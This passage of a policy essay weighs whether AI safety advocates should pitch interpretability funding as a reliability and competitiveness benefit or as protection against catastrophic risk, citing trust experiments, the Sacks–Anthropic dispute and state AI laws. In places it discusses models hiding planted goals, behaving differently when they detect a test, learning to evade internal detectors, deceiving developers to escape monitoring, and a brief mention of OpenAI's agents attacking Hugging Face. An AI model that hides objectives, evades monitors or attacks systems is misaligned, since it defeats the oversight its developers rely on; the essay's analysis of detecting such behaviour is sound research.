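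The team's examples of proxy tasks include finding the hidden goal of a model that researchers have trained to have one, and predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team also advises researchers to try simple methods first, even if these involve no interpretability. It discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test and checked whether it behaved worse.

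This makes drift harder to diagnose. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind gave safety reasons for publishing fewer studies of circuits and more results on practical tasks, and those reasons would have applied even if nobody had made the reliability argument to a government. Someone who noticed this shift among interpretability researchers in 2026 might still blame funders or customers.

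Their approach also shows that a measurable task need not be commercial, since no customer would pay to find a goal that the researchers planted themselves. Warner and Havens's argument suggests much the same remedy, which is to break a vague goal into smaller ones that people can tell they have reached.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the team's new approach is convenient for its employer, which sells AI, and some team members helped build the probes that Google put into Gemini. Second, a proxy task can displace the aim it stands for. Researchers could become excellent at finding planted goals by learning the habits of the people who plant them, without getting better at finding real ones.

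### Goodfire's commercial path

Goodfire is one example of what happens when customers pay for the research. The company presents interpretability as a set of tools that engineers could use to trace a fault to its cause, edit a model to remove the fault, or check a model for dangerous tendencies. In its 2025 essay, Goodfire lists both flattery and scheming as problems that are hard to monitor from outside. It is open about having both commercial and safety reasons for the work, and says that safety alone would justify it.

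Its main example is the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. According to Goodfire, OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that something was "off" about the model but had no way to diagnose the problem. With better tools, they might have traced it to a particular change inside the model. Goodfire recommends *model diffing*, in which engineers compare the internals of two versions of a model to see what training has changed, even when they don't know what to look for. The same comparison might reveal that a new version had acquired a hidden aim.

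However, customers don't pay equally for all of these uses. Rakuten needed to remove personal data from messages, and a company like that has little reason to pay to search another company's model for hidden objectives. Goodfire's scientific work, such as its study of the biology model Evo 2, also takes its research away from deception. Goodfire argues that this work still improves interpretability methods, because researchers can compare what they find inside a scientific model with known facts about the physical world.

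A company can use income from filters and genomics to pay for research on deception, and Goodfire's founders may well want to. But that research then depends on their priorities, which could change if sales fell or investors became impatient. A government agency is free of those pressures, but it wastes that freedom if it funds projects that Rakuten would buy anyway.

### When debugging tools help with deception

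The best reply is that drift does little harm if the tools transfer to work on catastrophic risk, since grants for debugging would then support that work too. Some transfer is very likely. Software that lets researchers quickly alter a large model's internals will help them whatever they are looking for. Better tests of cause and effect will also help, as will methods like model diffing that don't need a description of the fault in advance.

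Debugging tools are less likely to transfer to safety work if they need a symptom to start from. Debugging usually begins when a customer complains or a tester notices something odd, but a model that deceives people well gives nobody a reason to investigate. A tool that traces known errors to their source would be of little use until the first sign of deception, though valuable after that.

Tools that learn from labelled examples have a related weakness. A company can collect thousands of invented facts from its own chatbot, but nobody has a collection of models that secretly schemed against their developers, so researchers have to create artificial examples. A detector trained on those may learn to recognise features that real deception doesn't have.

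Deceptive plans may also be much rarer than ordinary errors, so a tool accurate enough to satisfy every customer could be nearly useless for detecting them. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If a chatbot invents facts in 1% of a million answers, the tool raises about 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones. A bank could use it, because a person or a second model that checked the flagged answers would find a real error about half the time. If only one answer in a million is part of a deceptive plan, the same tool with the same accuracy raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most one correct one, which the person checking them would have to recognise.

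Debugging could sometimes even make deception harder to detect. Customers want faults to disappear, which tempts a company to train its models against its own internal detectors, and Amodei warned that this could teach the models to evade those detectors. Researchers can reduce this danger by reserving some detectors for inspections, not training, but a customer who cares only about the error rate has no reason to ask for that.

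A funder could measure how well interpretability tools built for reliability also detect deception. AI Forge's winning teams already have to demonstrate their results to the Governing Council. The council could also ask each interpretability team to run its tool on a few models, some with planted objectives, without telling the team which ones. If this took up 5% of a $1.5m project, it would cost $75,000. Teams whose tools did badly would still have met the military's needs, and the council would know that it had to pay for work on detecting deception separately.

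## Does the argument cost advocates their credibility?

An advocate who wins money for interpretability will need the same officials again, to renew a grant or to act on an alarming result. She could lose their trust in two ways. A congressional aide might find a blog post in which she wrote that she works on interpretability because AI could kill everyone, and doubt her motives because she never raised the subject in his office. Even if he never finds the post, he might doubt her judgement if the banks and hospitals she talked about still don't use AI for their hardest work five years later.

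### A hidden motive and a failed promise

The damage depends on whether she used emphasis, omission or false assertion.

| What she did | If officials discover her main reason | If the promised benefit doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis: talked mostly about reliability but mentioned deception | They learn little, because she told them | They are disappointed but have another reason to continue |
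| Omission: left deception out | They wonder what else she left out | They have no other reason to continue |
| False assertion: denied her main reason, or promised a benefit she doubted | They catch her lying about why she came | They may find that she had expressed her doubts elsewhere |

Policymakers are fairly likely to find out when safety advocates choose an argument for tactical reasons, because advocates discuss their tactics in public. AE Studio, for example, published its account of how to talk to Republicans, and Republican staff can read it. The Federation of American Scientists memo avoids the worst of this problem by disclosing its author's safety fellowship.

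### When an environmental group talks about exports

The closest experiments concern carbon capture and storage, in which power plants trap carbon dioxide and pump it underground. Dutch energy companies and some environmental groups both supported the technology, and the public assumed they had different reasons. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, studied what happened when one side used the other's argument.

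He began with an online survey of 264 Dutch people. They rated their trust in environmental groups at 5.02 out of 7 and in industrial companies at 4.27, though they thought the two equally competent. They trusted the environmental groups more because they believed that these groups wanted to protect nature and public health, and that the companies wanted profit or a better image.

In the next study, 78 students read an argument supposedly from a group of either environmental organisations or industrial companies. Some read that the technology would reduce acidification, others that it would help Dutch exports. Students in a pilot study had found the two arguments equally credible. Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument fitted the motive people expected and 3.55 when it didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

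An environmental group that praises exports is a good stand-in for a safety advocate who talks about beating China. In *Just say what they expect you to say* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009), the same 78 students rated environmental groups 4.64 out of 7 for honesty when the groups made the environmental argument and 3.75 when they made the economic one. Industrial companies scored 3.58 for the economic argument, so the students thought an environmental group that made it was hardly more honest than a company. The evidence that trust also fell was weaker (*p* < 0.09).

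These groups had only about 20 students each, so the true drop in rated honesty could be very small or well over a point. The result also depends on the audience having expectations about the speaker. Students knew what environmental groups usually care about, but a grant officer may have no idea what an interpretability laboratory cares about. MIRI would probably surprise the officer by talking about exports, but a general science policy group might not.

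Terwel's last study on this subject is the most encouraging for advocates who want to give both reasons. He had 51 students read two arguments from industrial companies:

| Arguments from industrial companies | Trust (out of 7) | Perceived honesty (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

The companies lost trust when they claimed to care only about nature, but not when they also admitted an economic interest. Terwel didn't test environmental groups in this study. If the result applies to them, a safety advocate could talk about exports without seeming dishonest, as long as she also talked about safety, as people expect her to.

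### Whether admitting a motive helps

Marketing researchers Forehand and Grier (2003) found something similar in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* They varied how obvious it was that a company would gain from a good cause, and what the company said about its reasons. People rated the company lowest when the gain was obvious and the company claimed purely public-spirited motives. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* adds that the 160 students surveyed suspected deception only when they heard about the charitable goals without the profitable ones.

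*Sustainability or profitability?* (2015) reports three experiments on energy companies that invested in environmental measures. People suspected less greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than one is, when the companies gave economic reasons for the investments instead of environmental ones. Economic reasons reduced suspicion mainly among people who were not already very sceptical of organisations. Congressional staff, who regularly hear from lobbyists, may be harder to reassure.

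Van Prooijen (2019), in *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power*, ran three experiments in which energy companies seemed more sincere and trustworthy when they said they cared about the environment. Admitting a self-serving motive made no difference. This is evidence against the claim that disclosure builds trust, but it also suggests that disclosure does little harm.

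Most of this research concerns a company that may be hiding a selfish motive behind a noble one, whereas a safety advocate who talks only about competitiveness hides a fear for humanity behind a practical benefit. An aide who discovers this may be less angry than one who discovers that a charity was really selling something, but he may still conclude that she thought him too stupid or too partisan to hear her real reason.

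The companies in these experiments also admitted their motives at the start. An advocate who admits hers only after the aide has found her blog post can't expect the same response, because by then he has reason to think she would otherwise have kept them to herself.

In the first of two experiments in *Communicating climate science*, by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, people trusted climate scientists more when they believed the scientists wanted to inform them rather than persuade them to act. The second experiment showed that this effect depended on the style of the message. An interpretability researcher who asks for a grant is obviously trying to persuade, so she may do better to separate her account of what the tools can do from her request for money.

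### The people who already care

An advocate also has to keep the trust of people who share her main concern. Research on workplace diversity offers a warning here, because companies often justify a moral aim by its commercial benefits. In *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022), Georgeac and Rattan compared the "business case", that diversity improves performance, with the "fairness case", that it is right. They found that the business case was far more common among the 500 largest American companies. They then ran five experiments on how people reacted to the two:

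- 151 LGBTQ+ professionals expected to belong less at a company that made the business case than at one that made the fairness case, and found it less attractive.
- 371 job seekers in science and engineering took part in a similar experiment, in which the business case put off women but not men.
- 509 people took part in another experiment on women in these fields, which pointed to *social identity threat* as the cause. This is the worry that others will judge someone by the group she belongs to.
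- 480 people took part in an experiment on African American students, who expected to belong less after the business case than after either the fairness case or a control message.
- 1,019 people took part in the last experiment, which repeated the one on African American students with a smaller change in wording and also tested white participants.

An argument that may please shareholders can therefore put off the people a policy is meant to help. But the comparison with AI is loose, because these participants worried about how a company would treat people like them, and fear of deceptive AI isn't an identity of that kind. The experiments also didn't show that people thought the companies were lying. At most, they suggest that a researcher who wants to study deception might read a funding call about beating China and decide the programme isn't for her.

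Safety researchers do object to softened messages, but mostly because they find them misleading. Leahy and Alfour's charge of cowardice and Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's prospectus are both objections of this kind. Soares said that people who feared extinction looked "fishy" when they asked only for annual reports. His remark is similar to what Terwel found when speakers used arguments that didn't fit their known concerns.

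Some advocates may also dislike borrowing an opponent's values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, asked 249 American liberals whether they would use a message that appealed to conservative values. Those who supported the idea thought it would work, while those who opposed it worried about their integrity. A field that recruits people for their convictions may have many who share that worry, and it could lose some of its best researchers if a campaign embarrasses them.

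### When the benefit doesn't arrive

An advocate who is open about her motives can still lose trust by promising too much. People can go on believing a weak promise for a long time, as they have with the business case for diversity. In a 2015 survey of Harvard Business School alumni, 76% of those in senior executive positions believed that a more diverse workforce improved financial performance. But in a 2020 article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted, Ely and Thomas write that studies linking racial diversity to profits don't stand up to scrutiny.

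Support based on a business case may not survive bad results. According to Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working*, people who believe in the business case are more likely to support dropping diversity programmes when an organisation's performance falls. The account is secondhand and gives few details, but the reasoning is plausible, since someone who supports a programme only because it pays has no reason to keep it when it stops paying.

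An official who funded interpretability only for reliability could react in the same way. Suppose he is 80% confident that an advocate makes careful promises. In this invented example, careful advocates' promises come true 60% of the time and careless ones' 20%. After one failure, his confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 67%

and after two it falls to 50%. Now suppose instead that she had told him the benefit had only a one in three chance of arriving. Even a careful advocate's forecasts of that kind fail two times in three, so one failure would leave him 77% confident.

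This is a reason to make modest claims about probes that need little compute rather than promise that interpretability will open up high-stakes uses of AI. Advocates who argue from risk can also overstate their case. If they say a disaster is likely by a certain year and nothing happens, officials will remember. A claim that something *might* go wrong is harder to disprove, which protects the speaker but gives suspicious listeners less reason to believe it.

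### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

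David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

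Trump's AI advisor accused Anthropic of talking about danger in order to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

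A week later, Amodei responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He didn't name Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Sacks's post had prompted the statement. Amodei's best evidence concerned SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startup customers, so damaging startups would make no sense.

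This answers the charge about startups fairly well, but not the broader suspicion that Anthropic gains from regulation. A disclosure law also binds rivals as large as Anthropic, and a company that was using fear for profit would also deny it. Actions that cost the company money are better evidence than denials, such as Anthropic's refusal to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei mentioned.

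*Show Don't Tell* (2020) supports the idea that actions persuade better than statements. In four studies with 871 people in total, African American participants' expectations of an employer depended on evidence of how it treated minorities, not on what it said about diversity. An official who wonders whether a safety group cares about reliability would similarly learn more from the projects it funds than from its mission statement.

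The rest of Amodei's statement was mostly about American leadership. He mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan, and his wish to preserve America's lead. He didn't mention deceptive AI, and he referred to how little people understand about the way models learn only when defending Claude against the charge of political bias. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes him returning to Washington that December to mend relations, with winning the AI race as the common ground.

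When Sacks accused Anthropic of faking its fear, Amodei turned to the competitiveness argument. That may have been sensible diplomacy, and he also promised to stay "honest and straightforward". But a critic could easily conclude from the change of emphasis that Anthropic's message depended on who was complaining.

The dispute weakens the claim that openness about risk protects an advocate from suspicion. Clark had stated his fear in public, and Sacks still thought the company was scheming. An advocate therefore has to weigh two possible suspicions against each other. People may think she is frightening them for profit or power if she talks about catastrophe, but if she talks only about reliability, they may later think she was hiding her fear.

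Which costs more depends largely on the chance of discovery. Suppose that 30 of 100 officials distrust an advocate who is open about catastrophic risk, and only 5 distrust one who talks just about reliability. If her main reason comes out, 60 distrust her. (All these figures are invented.) With a probability *p* that it comes out, the expected number who distrust the second advocate is

5(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 5 + 55*p*

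This is more than 30 when *p* is above about 45%. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the cumulative chance passes that level in the sixth year. Someone who wants a single grant might stay silent without being discovered, but someone who plans a career in policy would probably be found out. She also risks other advocates' reputations, since an aide who feels that one safety advocate misled him may distrust the next.

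Much of Sacks's suspicion also depended on who was speaking. A university laboratory has no rivals to burden with rules. People could still suspect it of exaggerating to get grants, but that suspicion would apply just as easily to claims about commercial benefits as to claims about danger.

### What an open memo would say

Defenders of openness argue that an advocate who holds both beliefs and says so can't be caught hiding one of them. They are right, because an aide who finds her blog post learns only what she has already told him. But he may still suspect her on other grounds, as Sacks suspected Anthropic, and openness doesn't protect her credibility if she exaggerates the benefits.

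Disclosure needn't take up much of a memo. An invented example for a safety group might read:

> We recommend this programme mainly because advanced AI systems may learn to deceive their overseers, and we want a way to detect it. We also expect it to help agencies catch faults that ordinary testing misses. The evidence for this is good for screening requests and personal data, but weak so far for high-stakes decisions. A foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk funds our work.

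She could say this in a meeting in about half a minute. In a memo, the paragraph belongs on the first page, because an official who reads only the summary won't see a note in the author's biography. Naming the funder also matters, because it lets the official check her stated motives against something other than her word.

She could add what she would recommend if the two reasons supported different decisions. For example, she might say that she would still want to fund research on deception even if a cheaper method made products reliable, and that she would not count better chatbots as success if the tools couldn't find planted objectives. The official would then know before he signed which results would satisfy him but not her.

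Some organisations have no single main reason for supporting interpretability. Some of their staff may fear deceptive AI while others, like Potts, mostly want better models. Such an organisation can say in its memo that its staff disagree. This is more accurate than inventing a shared motive, and it gives an official who cares about only one of the reasons someone to call.

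## Does the argument weaken later risk-based rules?

Officials may copy a successful memo's reasons into a bill or an agency's instructions, where later readers will take them as the government's own account of the problem. If those reasons are all about reliability and competitiveness, they may give weak support to risk-based rules, the binding duties that lawmakers place on AI developers because of possible harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

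### A defective product or a danger to others

A model that nobody understands may simply be a bad product. It makes errors its buyer didn't expect, and the buyer bears the losses. The buyer can ask for a warranty, test the model for longer before paying, or go to a competitor, so a government can leave most of the problem to markets and contracts.

The same model may also endanger people who never bought it. If it helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the victims have no contract with the developer, and the paying customers may still be satisfied. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, and it is one of the oldest reasons for governments to regulate business.

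An official who thinks of opacity as a product defect would count only the harm to customers. In an invented example, a test of a model's internals costs $2m, saves customers an expected $500,000 in losses, and saves everyone else $5m. Customers won't pay $2m to save $500,000, so a developer that only wants to please them skips the test, and this official would conclude that the developer was right. An official who also counts harm to outsiders would require the test, because it saves $5.5m in total. Lawsuits could shift some of the $5m back to the developer, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

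Governments protect buyers, especially when buyers can't judge what they are getting. Drug companies have to show that their medicines work, and car makers have to fit seat belts. Someone who pays to use an AI model can't see inside it, so the reliability argument can support rules about testing and disclosure. It offers much less support for letting the state stop a company from selling a model that its customers like. Safety advocates would want the state to have that power if a popular model seemed to be deceiving its overseers.

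### How an opponent could use the argument

The trouble might begin with a 2027 statute in which Congress funds interpretability research. The statute's findings, its opening statements of fact, describe opaque AI as an obstacle to adoption. Congress tells the agency in charge to help industry make AI more dependable, and the agency measures its success by the share of American companies that use AI. In 2031 the agency's staff find worrying signs inside a popular model and propose requiring developers to inspect new models for hidden objectives before release.

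A trade association objects, and its lawyer points out that Congress saw opacity as an obstacle to adoption, that adoption has doubled since, and that inspections would slow it. She quotes safety advocates' own memos in support. If the dispute reaches a court, the judges must decide whether Congress gave the agency this power. Congress's findings create no duties by themselves, but judges use them to interpret unclear wording in a statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

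This scenario requires an agency that has some power over companies and tries to extend it. The agencies behind AI Forge don't regulate AI developers. A duty to inspect models would almost certainly need a new statute, and its drafters could write new findings. The old findings would then matter little except as something to cite in debate.

However, opponents of regulation already argue that it slows adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. An advocate who had told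 the same officials that adoption was the reason to fund interpretability would be badly placed to reply that some things matter more. But CCIA could make its argument whether or not safety advocates had talked about adoption.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and the new descriptions of the institutes' work show how economic aims can enter an agency's mandate.

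Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, made the adoption argument himself when he announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the change would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

The institute's remit changed less than its name. Kyle added a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised at its launch in 2023 that it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore called the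 change a "significant departure" from the original mandate, but Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

The institute's remit still included extreme risks. In the same statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He repeated the warning in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, adding that the country must not ignore these risks (Kyle, 2025). That July the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15m for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The government had promoted the institute as good for growth,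 but it was still funding the kind of work that safety advocates most wanted.

The American change went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, Lutnick complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers and help them write voluntary standards. The previous administration had set up the office to study the dangers of AI. The department now also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which meant opposing some rules that might reduce those dangers.

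Under its mandate, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An opponent could later quote the word "demonstrable" against any attempt to look for hidden objectives, because nobody can demonstrate an objective that a model hides well. The department mentions backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. To search an American model for them, CAISI's staff would have to rely on a more general line about threats within systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad".

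Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for ARI that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Testing for weapons risks did continue, as MacKenzie's view implied, but the attitude to regulation changed as Carvao described. The change took away no power to make rules, because the institute had none under either name.

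Interpretability advocates probably had little to do with either change. Kyle made his announcement a month before comments on the AI Action Plan were due, and those comments went to a different government. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office. In 2026, despite the narrower mandate, the Trump administration arranged for new models to be tested before release once it became alarmed by what they could do.

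### Support for research and opposition to rules

The White House's AI Action Plan both backs interpretability and discourages state regulation. According to the text archived by AGORA, it calls for the budget office to have agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and limit the money if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's duties. The plan promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it doesn't say who decides which laws are prudent.

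The plan opposed red tape for the sake of American leadership and supported interpretability mainly for military reasons. It didn't use either policy to justify the other, and it never argued that better research would make rules unnecessary. Republicans in Congress had tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws before the plan came out, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to drop it.

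The closest thing to a link is in the plan's section on adoption, where the White House lists "a complex regulatory landscape" among the causes of slow uptake, alongside distrust and poor understanding. For someone whose only aim is adoption, opacity and regulation are both obstacles, and a government might sensibly use research to reduce opacity while also cutting rules. But the same list includes a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk, so even that person has a reason to want some rules.

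The Federation of American Scientists, which had made the reliability argument itself, objected to the funding limits because it thought they could let the administration block state rules at its discretion. It also opposed *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, as long as Congress had set no national standards. It defended state laws as a chance to develop good practice for "responsible AI adoption". An organisation can therefore make the reliability argument and later use it to support regulation.

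### Meat inspectors and German buyers

Governments have made binding rules for commercial reasons before. Around 1880, Germany, France, Italy and several other European countries banned American pork, saying it carried trichinae, parasitic worms that can infect people. American farmers and meat packers lost some of their best markets. Congress responded in 1890 and 1891 with federal inspection, which exporters wanted because European governments didn't trust the packers' word. Germany lifted its ban in 1891, and others soon did the same.

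The commercial motive affected who got the protection. Under the 1891 law, inspectors used microscopes to check pork for worms only if it was going to a country that demanded this, such as Germany. Most pork sold to Americans was not checked this way.

Much stronger rules followed in 1906. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants, and investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of it. Sales fell at home and abroad. The large packers had resisted tougher inspection, but many now saw that a government stamp could win customers back, and they fought mainly over the details and the cost. The resulting law set cleanliness standards and required inspection of animals before and after slaughter. Packers could not sell meat across state lines unless it passed inspection, and taxpayers paid for the inspectors.

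The export argument for meat inspection did not prevent binding rules fifteen years later. It may have helped, because the government already had inspectors and the industry already knew the value of their approval. But it took a public scandal to get the stronger law. Meat inspection also mostly protects people who buy and eat meat. It shows that a government may strictly regulate a quality defect that buyers can't detect themselves. It is weaker evidence that a government will regulate dangers to outsiders, since no foreign customer will refuse an American model because it might harm somebody else.

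### A market law with duties about risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The main basis for this act is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Another article of the treaty, on data protection, supports some of the limits on police use of biometric systems. The act's stated purpose, in Article 1, is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

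European lawmakers used this commercial basis to impose duties about risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. According to the preamble, the risks to consider include problems with controlling a model and keeping it aligned with human intentions.

Market law can support such duties because different national safety rules obstruct trade, so replacing them with one set of rules helps the market whatever the rules are about. Article 114 also requires the European Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health and safety. The legal basis is therefore weak evidence of lawmakers' motives, since even a lawmaker who cared only about catastrophe would have had to write about the internal market.

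That basis can also be a weakness. In 1998 the EU banned most tobacco advertising, using an earlier version of the same treaty article. Germany challenged the ban, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled it, partly because forbidding advertisements on posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. Germany had used the law's commercial purpose to defeat a health rule, much as the trade association does in the invented American case. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban, which survived a second challenge. The commercial purpose made regulation harder and narrower but did not prevent it.

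### Three states legislate about catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed risk-based rules for AI developers since groups made the reliability argument to the White House in March 2025.

| Law | Signed | In force from | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | First law of its kind in the country |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Late 2025, later amended | 1 January 2027 | New oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
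| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |

The findings in California's SB 53 begin with the state's leadership in AI and the benefits to its economy (law's text copied in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Further on, legislators say that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". They then discuss AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and name catastrophic risk as the problem the law aims to address.

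The duties follow from this last purpose. Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

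California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California enacted this rule two months after the White House made a case for interpretability that left out this danger.

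The law doesn't require developers to study a model's internals, and Amodei had thought such a mandate premature. But developers can report deception only if they notice it, so the conscientious ones have a new reason to want better tools for detecting it, and the less conscientious have a reason not to look for it.

New York and Illinois followed California closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended New York law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. In May 2026, Illinois senators rewrote their bill with an amendment, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that contains no findings, so an opponent has no statement of commercial purpose to quote. Governor JB Pritzker made the third-party argument when he signed the bill, saying that without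 such laws a few companies could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

The Illinois bill also passed easily, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Legislators voted in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack can't explain their support.

These laws show that the reliability argument did not make risk-based rules impossible, but it may still have weakened them, since nobody knows what the states would have passed without it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. But the veto came in 2024, before the campaign in Washington, and Illinois has since gone further than California by requiring audits. A more serious problem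 with this evidence is that advocates made the argument to federal officials, and legislators in California, New York and Illinois may never have heard it. If the argument does weaken support for regulation, the effect should be easier to see in Washington.

### The fight over preemption

The Trump administration has repeatedly opposed state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. In December 2025 the president signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these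 steps is a statute, and as of early December 2026 no act of Congress overrides the California, New York or Illinois laws.

Pressure from the White House can still be effective. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that resembled SB 53. It would have required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

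The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would place duties on the largest developers. But the original version would also have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws.

The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, changed its prospects. On 19 November Trahan published an outline for what she calls "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

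So far, opponents of state rules have mostly relied on other arguments. At a panel on 1 December, the head of CCIA complained about conflicting state requirements and the cost to small businesses, and said companies needed one consistent standard. In Keith's account, he agreed with the other panellists that AI needs more oversight, and did not argue that opacity is merely a quality problem for customers to sort out.

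Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have also combined the two kinds of reason without obvious difficulty. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. He lists catastrophic risk first, and mentioning American leadership did not weaken the duties in his bill.

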